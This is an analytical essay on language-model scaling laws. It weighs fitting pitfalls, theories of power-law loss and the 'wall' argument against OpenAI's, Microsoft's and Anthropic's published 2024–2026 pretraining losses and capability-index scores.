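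Even then, the cause might be something other than scale. The laws describe well-tuned training on fresh text, so a bad learning rate or heavily repeated documents could also raise the loss. An outsider who uses a published formula can also easily reach the wrong conclusion. A measured loss of 1.88 at 10²⁶ operations would be much worse than the 2022 constants predict, but it would match the refit's prediction. The fair comparison is with smaller runs by the same developer, using the same data and tokenizer.

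### Pitfalls of fitting and extrapolating

Chinchilla used less than 10²⁴ operations, so the lower rows of the table extend the formula well past anything its makers had trained. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting* that the choice of equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change the resulting law, and with it a study's conclusions.

Two equations can fit the available data about equally well and still imply different returns on compute. Over a narrow range, a slow fall in loss towards zero looks much like a faster fall towards a positive limit. The compute law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 has no term for irreducible loss, so its predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula, which has such a term, to simulate losses at the small scales of the 2020 study, and then fitted the 2020 law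 to them. They got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported for runs with a fixed batch size. In the same simulation, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends would have to level off. They calculated where two of their laws would contradict each other. Their recipe added data so slowly that one law would eventually predict a lower loss than the other allowed for that much data. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, which is not far above the compute used to train Chinchilla two years later. They conjectured that models might have extracted all the reliable information in text by that point. The Chinchilla recipe avoids the contradiction because it increases data much faster.

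A fit can also fail because the runs are too similar. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data always rise together, and many pairs of penalties fit the losses equally well. Their predictions differ only at other ratios, which developers often want to use because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested how well equations fitted to runs at fixed ratios predicted loss at other ratios. The Chinchilla equation accounted for an average of 78% of the variation in loss, and Kaplan and colleagues' equation for 50%.

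*Skaling* (2026) compared errors inside and far outside the fitted range. When the Chinchilla equation was fitted to one large grid of runs, its error was about three times as large far outside the range as inside it. When it was fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, its error inside the range was higher, and its error far outside was about four times that. A new equation that combines features of both older laws cut this far-outside error by more than 80%, but it barely improved on the Chinchilla equation far outside the range when both were fitted to the full grid. Fitting to more varied runs therefore removed much of the need for a better equation.

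Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the best achievable losses bend slightly away from a straight line. Fits to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their data gave different forecasts, and their formula left out the bend. Small errors like this grow with every factor of ten, so a forecast for a tenfold increase deserves much more trust than one for a ten-thousandfold increase.

### Why the loss might follow a power law

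A good theory would help predict how far the curves extend. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had none, which made it hard to know when to trust their laws. Several candidate theories now exist.

One of them, which Michaud and colleagues call the quantization model, starts from the fact that some patterns in text are much more common than others. On this account, a language model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, roughly in order of how often they help. Gradient descent tends to produce this order. A pattern that matters for one token in a thousand turns up about 500 times in a batch of half a million tokens, so nearly every update pushes the parameters towards learning it. A pattern that matters for one token in a billion turns up about once in 2,000 batches.

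Suppose that the *k*-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*a*), and that every unlearned pattern adds the same amount to the loss each time it occurs. Once a model has learned the *n* most common patterns, its remaining reducible loss is the total frequency of the rest, which roughly follows a power law, 1/*n*^*a*. If *a* is 0.34, a model that learns ten times as many patterns still has 46% of its reducible loss. The average loss falls smoothly even if the model learns each pattern suddenly. Returns diminish because the remaining patterns are rare, but they can still be important, since a specialist may need a fact that few texts mention.

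This account predicts how the parameter and data exponents are related. If the number of patterns a model can hold is proportional to its parameters, the parameter exponent is *a*. If the model must also see each pattern a certain number of times, the data exponent should be *a*/(1 + *a*). The original Chinchilla constants come fairly close to this, with a predicted data exponent of 0.25 and a fitted one of 0.28. The better-fitted constants from the refit give 0.26 predicted and 0.37 fitted, which is evidence against at least this simple version of the theory.

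In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu looks for the cause inside the model. A layer's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. A language model has to represent far more features than its width has room for, so the features overlap and interfere, which adds a loss proportional to 1/width. Successive layers mostly average out one another's errors, leaving a loss proportional to 1/depth. The number of parameters, *N*, grows roughly as depth times width squared. If width and depth grow in proportion, *N* grows as the cube of the width, and these losses fall as 1/*N*^(1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is very close to the fitted 0.34 and 0.35. Liu also derives a one-third exponent for training time, which lies between the two fitted data exponents.

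These theories predict similar curves from different causes, so the curve alone can't show which is right. In all of them, the exponents depend on either the text or the design of the model, and a developer could change both. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that simple theoretical cases would give exponents of about one half, well above what they had measured, and urged future designers to try to raise the measured exponents.

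### Coveney and Succi's wall

In July 2025, four months before Cadwalladr's article, the physical scientists Coveney and Succi (2025) argued against the whole approach in *The wall confronting large language models*. They claim that the exponents are too small for language models ever to become reliable enough for science at a tolerable cost. They do not argue that progress has stopped. They describe the exponents as positive and "wall-free, for now", and consider the debate about a coming wall a side issue.

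Coveney and Succi compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, a standard method that estimates a quantity from random samples. In Monte Carlo simulation, the error falls with an exponent of 1/2, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes 100 times the computation, which scientists already consider a lot. For language models, Coveney and Succi take 0.1 as the most optimistic exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, so a tenfold reduction takes 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources. With an exponent of 0.05 for computing power, it takes 10²⁰ times as much.

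Coveney and Succi argue that the property that lets a model learn also keeps its errors from shrinking. The model turns well-behaved inputs into outputs with fat tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, and estimating fat-tailed quantities accurately takes far more data. They also cite a mathematical result from Calude and Longo that larger data sets contain more spurious correlations, which adds to the problem. If models also train on text that other models wrote, Coveney and Succi expect the errors to accumulate until more data makes the model worse.

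The arithmetic is right, but it applies to the wrong quantity. Kaplan and colleagues' exponents describe the total loss, including the part that no predictor could remove. In the Chinchilla formula that part is 1.69, so no amount of compute or data could reduce a loss of 1.92 by a factor of ten. A model wouldn't need such a reduction to be accurate, because even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.69.

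The reducible loss is a more sensible target. With the exponents of 0.155 to 0.178 that Pearce and Song give, reducing it by a factor of ten takes between about 400,000 and 3 million times the compute:

| Quantity to reduce | Exponent | Compute for a tenfold reduction | Compute for a halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total loss, as Coveney and Succi calculate | 0.05 | 10²⁰ times | about 1 million times |
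| Reducible loss, original Chinchilla constants | 0.155 | about 3 million times | about 90 times |
| Reducible loss, refit | 0.178 | about 400,000 times | about 50 times |

Coveney and Succi write that DeepMind's later work conveys essentially the same message as the 2020 paper. Both do show diminishing returns, but the correction lowers Coveney and Succi's estimate of the compute required by a factor of more than ten trillion. Pearce and Song had published the correction a year earlier, along with the advice to include an irreducible term. A tenfold reduction in reducible loss would still require 400,000 times as much compute, which is beyond any developer's reach, but a company that can increase its compute a hundredfold could halve the reducible loss.

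A second gap in the argument is that loss doesn't directly measure wrong answers. It is an average over every token, while a scientist cares whether the result is correct. By the formula, the total losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by about 3%, yet Chinchilla gave 19% fewer wrong answers on MMLU with the same compute. If error rates fell with compute at an exponent of 0.05, an improvement of that size would have taken nearly 70 times the compute. One pair of models can't establish a general rule, but it does show that the exponent for loss doesn't carry over directly to error rates.

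The fat-tail explanation is more speculative. Coveney and Succi call it a likely candidate but do not derive the measured exponents from it, and they concede that the balance between learning and accuracy depends heavily on details. Small exponents also follow from the frequency of patterns or from overlapping features, and neither explanation implies that errors must accumulate.

A model that relied on spurious correlations would do badly on text it had not seen. Coveney and Succi object that testing on held-back text from the same collection may mostly reward memorization. However, Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web text that they had not used for training. Losses on these texts were somewhat higher than on the held-back text, but the two fell in parallel as the models grew. Useful regularities therefore still outweighed spurious ones at those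 scales.

Coveney and Succi make their strongest claim about language models used without an outside check. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in only one attempt out of ten, and a program can recognize a correct solution. Fifty independent attempts will then include at least one success 99.5% of the time, with no change in the model's loss. Coveney and Succi doubt that agents built from language models will overcome those models' limits, but they see promise in systems where a model proposes ideas and something else evaluates them. Without such a check, a scientist has to rely on the model's own accuracy, so the large amount of compute and data needed to lower its loss matters much more.

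## Did pretraining stall? The record from GPT-4 to late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, showed that the model's loss on the company's own code lay on a curve that OpenAI had fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Such comparisons can show whether scaling still works, but the leading companies kept the losses of later models secret. Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge pretraining by leaks and finished products.

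### Orion, Behemoth and Gemini 3

The doubts of November 2024 centred on Orion, OpenAI's next large model. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, gathered the press reports in a column that the Taipei Times carried. Bloomberg News had reported that Orion was not much better than GPT-4 at coding and that Google was getting only small improvements in its Gemini models. Anthropic was late with a new version of Claude. Executives at all three companies had told Olson that progress wasn't levelling off, but she gave this little weight because they had an obvious reason to say so.

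Olson expected AI to follow an S-curve, in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again until a new approach takes over. She thought the second slow phase had arrived and would give businesses and regulators time to catch up. By February 2025 the idea had appeared in writing on AI law. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that rules based on the scale of pretraining could lose their effectiveness, because pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and companies were turning to reasoning at inference time.

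Olson contrasted the reports with a belief that models would keep getting exponentially better, but the scaling laws did not predict this. A modest gain over GPT-4 could have been just what OpenAI's curve predicted. The reports were also about how well Orion wrote code, which depends on later training as well as pretraining.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Andrej Karpathy put its pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. Sam Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it wouldn't crush benchmarks. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time.

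GPT-4.5 got a lukewarm reception. Karpathy found it a little better at everything, but in ways that were hard to point to. He posted five unlabeled pairs of answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 on X, and most voters preferred GPT-4's answer in four of the five. In April OpenAI released the much cheaper GPT-4.1 and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July because the new model did as well or better on many tasks.

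GPT-4.5 was a commercial disappointment, but that is only indirect evidence about pretraining. It could have predicted text better than any earlier OpenAI model and still sold badly, because larger models cost more to run and customers could already use reasoning models such as o1, which did far better at competition mathematics. The comparison of five pairs of answers is also weak evidence, because the sample is tiny.

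Meta had trouble with an even larger project. In April 2025 it previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta still hadn't released the model when Cadwalladr's article appeared.

Behemoth's delay could reflect diminishing returns from scaling, but it could also reflect bad management. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) blames Meta's weak record in AI on dysfunction and turnover among its leaders. The essay counts five companies that could afford to develop a leading model, and judges that three of them were spending the money without success. If the other two were succeeding, one company's failed project is weak evidence that large training runs had stopped working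 for everyone.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, the day after the second of Cadwalladr's two posts. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, attributed its gains to improvements in both pretraining and later training. He wrote on X that the jump in pretraining from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any his team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Marc Andreessen had said the opposite a year earlier. Both statements are weak evidence because neither man gave a loss or an amount of compute, and Vinyals also had a product to promote.

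### OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 to 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models, meaning its models after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. He wanted AI companies to agree on loss levels that none would pass until they could better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had held back from training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

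OpenAI gives approximate figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 2026 model that it doesn't name. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the values in between from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token, which is *e* to the power of minus the loss:

| Base model | Released | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
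| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | May and September 2024 | about 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| Unnamed model | | about 0.76 | 46.8% |

In the two years from GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by only 0.008. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, saw little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was the exception. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the change was large. OpenAI's models still became more capable while pretraining changed little. For example, o3 could do far more than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* found that the industry's best score on an index combining many capability benchmarks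 grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) measured the change of pace for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's series. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the newer rate, the loss fell by nearly 0.12 in the nine months to November, compared with less than 0.02 had the older rate continued.

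Even the slow line is kinder to the years after GPT-4 than the individual figures are. It starts with GPT-3.5, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08. From GPT-4 to o3, the average fall was only about 0.004 a year. The steep line, on the other hand, covers less than a year of releases, so it is a good description of 2026 but a weak basis for a forecast. (Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.)

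The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 40% to 47%. These probabilities multiply along a text, so the gain grows with the text's length. Over ten tokens, which might be one line of code, the newer model assigns the actual text about 4.5 times as much probability as GPT-4 did. Over a hundred tokens, the factor is more than three million.

Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor, so the change can also be expressed as a saving in storage space. A program can use a model's predictions to store text in fewer bits by giving likely tokens short codes. The minimum number of bits per token is the loss divided by ln 2, which is 1.31 for GPT-4 and 1.10 for the model with a loss of 0.76. A program using the newer model could therefore store OpenAI's code in about 16% less space than one using GPT-4.

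### Microsoft's and Anthropic's figures

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, soon announced that the base version of the company's MAI-2 model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, as Mowshowitz records. That is a typical probability of 44.1%, which Suleyman said was close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures are directly comparable because Microsoft used the same text and tokenizer as OpenAI.

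MAI-2 is only one model, and Microsoft, a long-standing partner of OpenAI, has unusual access to OpenAI's test data. Still, the figure shows that a second company trained a model that predicted this text much better than GPT-4.5 did, and better than any model OpenAI released before 2026.

Anthropic followed on 4 December, when Kaplan published its loss curve beside OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, reports that Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which has a markedly lower loss. Anthropic had a flat stretch too, with almost the same loss for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, according to IT之家.

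Anthropic's loss curve can't show whether Claude predicts text better than GPT, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The shapes are similar even though the companies use different data and code. At both, successive models had nearly equal losses in 2024 and early 2025, and losses fell markedly in 2026. A fault in OpenAI's test text couldn't have produced the fall at Anthropic.

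Losses can also stay flat, though, because a company built successive products on the same base model and changed only the later training. The flat line then shows that the company released no new pretraining work, but not what new work would have achieved. Google's position is harder to judge because at the end of November Mowshowitz was still calling on the company to publish its losses, so no published figure supported Vinyals's claim about Gemini 3.

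### Doubts about the measurement

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company made its measurements. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible.

One possible cause is that OpenAI switched tokenizers, from cl100k to o200k, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the series may not correct for this change. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens. Because each token covers more text, the average surprise per token goes up even when the model predicts the text just as well.

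Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950, an invented figure, under the new one. At a loss of 0.91 per token, GPT-4's total loss on the file is 910. A new model with the same total would have a loss of 910 / 950, or 0.96, per token. GPT-4o, at 0.904 per token, would have a total of 859. That is an improvement of nearly 6%, although the published per-token losses differ by less than 1%.

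An uncorrected change of this kind would make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026, long after GPT-4o introduced the new tokenizer, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Suleyman proposes that companies report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total surprise by the text's length in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that the test text is also small. A small sample makes each model's measured loss uncertain, but it matters less for comparisons because all the models are tested on the same text. A passage that is unusually hard to predict raises every model's loss, so only error that differs between two models affects their comparison.

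Suppose that the difference between two models' loss on a single token typically varies by about 1 around its average. With 10,000 independent tokens, the average difference would be uncertain by about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The tokens in a program aren't independent, so the true uncertainty might be several times that. On such a sample, the gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 would be too small to distinguish from chance, but the fall of about 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 would be far too large to be chance.

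A more serious limitation is that the whole series measures how well models predict code from a single company. Pachocki concedes that this would be a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. A milder version of the problem could affect the later models. If OpenAI put more code into the training data in 2026, its models would get better at predicting code without improving as much at predicting novels or medical textbooks. Raschka names the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that could bring gains.

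New models might also have an advantage because their training data includes code similar to OpenAI's. Even when the test files are held out, similar files can remain in the training data, because programmers copy and adapt each other's work. If earlier GPT models wrote some of the code, it would be easier still for their successors to predict. But MAI-2 is evidence against familiarity as the main cause, because it reached 0.819 without that advantage, unless Microsoft trained it on OpenAI's internal code.

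These doubts are more about the size of the fall than about whether it happened. OpenAI could settle much of the matter by publishing the same series in bits per byte for several kinds of text, and Pachocki himself thinks comparing old and new models on general text would be informative.

### What the flat stretch says about returns on compute

Raschka would have liked to see OpenAI's graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI plotted the loss against the date, but the first step of the sceptics' argument is about compute and data. A flat line over time could mean that OpenAI trained much larger models without lowering the loss, or equally that it trained hardly any such models.

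GPT-4.5 helps to tell these apart. It came out in the middle of the flat stretch with a loss of 0.876, clearly below the earlier GPT-4o (0.904) and the later o3 (0.902). If its much greater compute was the main reason, extra compute was still lowering the loss in early 2025, and pretraining had not reached a plateau. For the rest of that year, OpenAI nevertheless went back to base models that predicted less well. The most likely reason is the cost of running a model as large as GPT-4.5, although the company also had a cheaper way to improve its products. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to training after pretraining and to the shift to reasoning models.

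It is harder to say whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as it should have. On the original Chinchilla constants, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the reducible loss. The irreducible loss on OpenAI's code must be below 0.76, because a model has reached that level. GPT-4's loss was 0.91, so more than 0.15 of it was reducible, and a tenfold increase in compute should have removed more than 0.04. The loss fell by 0.034. By this estimate, GPT-4.5 (code-named Orion) fell short, as reports in 2024 suggested.

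But the shortfall could come from the tokenizer. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for it, GPT-4.5's loss would be 0.832 in the old units. The fall in loss would then be 0.078, while the smallest fall the formula allows would rise only to about 0.055. Karpathy's factor of ten is also approximate, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their constants to much smaller models and ordinary text. Only OpenAI can check GPT-4.5 against the curve it expected.

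The same uncertainty makes it hard to convert the fall of 2026 into a return on compute. Suppose that OpenAI had changed nothing except the amount of compute, and that each tenfold increase removed 29% of the reducible loss. The increase it would have needed to get from 0.904 to 0.76 depends heavily on the irreducible loss:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss at 0.904 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Compute needed |
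| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.504 | 0.36 | about 10 times |
| 0.50 | 0.404 | 0.26 | about 20 times |
| 0.60 | 0.304 | 0.16 | about 75 times |
| 0.65 | 0.254 | 0.11 | about 280 times |

If OpenAI increased its compute by less than this, its methods or data must have improved as well. If it increased compute by more, the returns were worse than the formula predicts. We can't tell which from the timing alone, so the steep fall in 2026 doesn't refute diminishing returns on compute.

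Raschka nevertheless reads the series as confirming his 2025 claim that pretraining was not plateauing but had become boring next to reinforcement learning. The claim has held up well as a judgment of what more pretraining could achieve, and GPT-4.5 was already evidence for it when he made it. But it was too generous a description of the base models OpenAI was releasing, which, apart from GPT-4.5, had barely improved since GPT-4.

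In 2024, Marcus claimed that scaling was hitting diminishing returns, and Reuters attributed to Sutskever the view that it had plateaued. Both claims were fair descriptions of OpenAI's base models, as the company's own figures now confirm, though executives at the leading companies were denying any slowdown at the time.

The forecast many people drew from this was wrong. Olson expected a lasting slow phase, and Storm wrote in 2025 that generative AI had already peaked. Within about a year of Cadwalladr's article, the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen many times as much as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Part of the mistake was to assume that the base models companies released were the best they could train. GPT-4.5's price, which the sceptics took as a sign of failure, was also a clue that OpenAI had a better predictor than the ones it was selling cheaply.

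### OpenAI's explanation of the fall

OpenAI attributes the fall in 2026 mostly to research and computing investments that took a long time to produce results, and to a lesser extent to AI automating its own development. Pachocki adds that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The delay between investment and results would explain how a long flat stretch could come before a sudden improvement, since a company can work for years on better methods and larger data centres before releasing a model that uses them.

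It is the company's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute. The gain would support the original case for scaling if it came mostly from larger runs. If better methods produced most of it, that would fit Sutskever's view that the field was returning to an age of research, though he did not expect the benefit to show up in pretraining. Anthropic's experience points at least partly to methods, since most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations.

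Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. If the loss kept falling at the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the earlier rate. Pachocki also thinks AI could bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, as it did in mathematics, though he notes that deep learning research depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

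His post also predicts that the loss will again fall more slowly as models approach the irreducible loss, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. This could be true, because the last reducible errors may take the most understanding to remove. But OpenAI could also use this argument to present a future plateau as a sign of success. The loss alone would not show whether a model had learned nearly everything predictable or had stopped learning.

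## How gains in prediction relate to gains in ability

The second step of the sceptics' argument is that smaller falls in loss bring smaller gains in ability. OpenAI's models are a good test, because their prediction loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and o3. If the step were right, their abilities should hardly have improved in that time.

### Loss beside a capability index

In December 2026 Kaplan compared the losses of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The index uses item response theory, a method for scoring exams. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model by finding the numbers that best fit all the results together, so researchers can compare two models that haven't been run on the same benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them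 internal, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Few results link the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's charts:

| Model | Loss (each company's own scale) | Score on Anthropic's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
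| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The three Sonnet models have the same loss, but the last scored more than ten points above the first. GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index. Measurement error is unlikely to explain a gap that large, since on the public index Epoch AI gives o3 a 90% confidence interval about three points wide. (The step from 130 to 132.9 might mean very little.)

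GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. This was Kaplan's main objection to a shared limit on loss, which would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. A low loss doesn't guarantee a high score, and the loss doesn't measure whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards. According to Faisal, Kaplan says loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

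Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o is a fairer test of how better prediction affects ability, since neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher. Epoch AI measured gains of 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so 10 points is about 20 months of progress. This figure is rough because the two indexes use slightly different scales, and GPT-4.5 may also have had better later training. Still, GPT-4.5 seems to have gained something from its extra compute.

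A model can also have a lower loss but a worse multiple-choice score, because the loss at a token depends only on the probability of the correct token, while the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose one model gives the right option a probability of 0.40 and the most likely wrong option 0.30. It picks the right option, with a loss of 0.92. A second model gives the right option 0.45 and one wrong option 0.50. Its loss is lower, at 0.80, but it picks the wrong option.

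Developers can even raise the loss without harming the finished model. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training and leaving the test text in a different format from the training text. A small difference in loss between two base models may therefore come from such choices and be a poor guide to which model is the better starting point.

### Faster falls in loss without a faster index

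Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss was falling about seven times as fast in 2026 as before, though other ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If loss drove ability closely, the faster fall should have shown up on the index.

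OpenAI's scores in the table fit this. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points in 11 months while the loss did not change. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points in 19 months while the loss fell by 0.14. The index rose somewhat faster per year in the period when prediction did not improve.

Techkoll summarises an explanation that three METR researchers suggested in a note on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and both indexes let a model write as many as it needs. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from this skill in some years and more from better prediction in others, while total progress stayed fairly steady. METR describes such notes as unfinished and less reviewed than its reports. The explanation is plausible, but it works only if one source of progress slowed at about the time the other sped up.

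The index may also be poor at detecting a change of pace. Its units come from the statistical model, so a rise from 170 to 180 may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. Progress could therefore speed up or slow down and still appear as a straight line.

Either way, the sceptics' second step is wrong as a general claim about AI models, because OpenAI achieved a 22-point gain with practically no fall in loss. A sceptic can still defend the step by restricting it to gains from pretraining alone. That version may well be true, but it matters to the industry only if nothing else makes up for slower pretraining, which is the sceptics' third step.

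### Abilities that appeared at particular losses

Jakub Pachocki thinks that the loss matters more than these comparisons suggest. In his account for OpenAI, pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and later training only draws them out. He matches the company's models to what they could newly do:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | New ability, according to Pachocki |
| --- | --- |
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
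| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of written reasoning |
| below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

The last row is the most striking. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and it began getting results once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. In Pachocki's view, o3's success doesn't count against loss as a guide to ability either, because GPT-4 could already make good use of written reasoning, which prompted OpenAI to develop that ability through further training. The 22 points would then be a delayed result of an ability that GPT-4 had already gained in pretraining.

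Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. This weakens the table as evidence, since he matched abilities to losses only after seeing both. Mowshowitz accepts the story about mathematics but questions whether the lower loss caused the jump. OpenAI also improved its reinforcement learning and its use of inference compute over the same period. Almost any quantity that changed steadily would line up with the new abilities just as well.

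Anthropic's 2026 models allow a partial check on this objection, because Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models as well as the released ones. Comparing models that date from within a few months of each other removes some of the general improvement over time:

| Unreleased model (2026): loss and index | Released model: loss and index | Difference in loss | Difference in index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
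| August: 0.238, 175.8 | Fable 5.1: 0.248, 174.6 | 0.010 | 1.2 |
| September: 0.231, 181.8 | Opus 5.5: 0.243, 177.4 | 0.012 | 4.4 |
| November: 0.225, 186.3 | Fable 5.2: 0.237, 179.4 | 0.012 | 6.9 |

The model with the lower loss scored higher each time, as Pachocki would expect. But almost the same difference in loss came with a 1.2-point difference in score in the first pair and a 6.9-point difference in the last, so the size of the drop in loss doesn't reliably predict the size of the gain in score. The control for time is also imperfect, because a company usually finishes a model well before releasing it, and the later stages of the unreleased models' training were probably more recent too.

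Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 come closer to a controlled comparison because, according to 机器之心, Anthropic put them through later training in the same batch. Fable's loss was 0.006 lower and its score was 2 points higher. A model with lower loss would be expected to score higher, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

A convincing test would give identical reinforcement learning to several base models with different losses and compare the results. Anthropic and OpenAI could both run this test. Until one of them publishes it, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Pachocki's, that better prediction probably helps, though the amount varies and nobody can yet forecast it.

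### How small gains compound

The second step also depends on what counts as a small gain. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a tiny improvement in accuracy can make a large difference in tasks with many steps.

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *t* steps in a row right with probability *p*^*t*. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the task about 90% of the time. A benchmark of single steps would show this as a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, so the model would seem to have nearly stopped improving.

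Turning the formula round gives the length of task that a model completes with a chosen probability *s*:

length = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Reliability per step | Success on a 100-step task | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | almost never | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

With each row, accuracy rises by a tenth as much as it did in the row before, but the model can complete tasks ten times as long. When errors are rare, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles that length.

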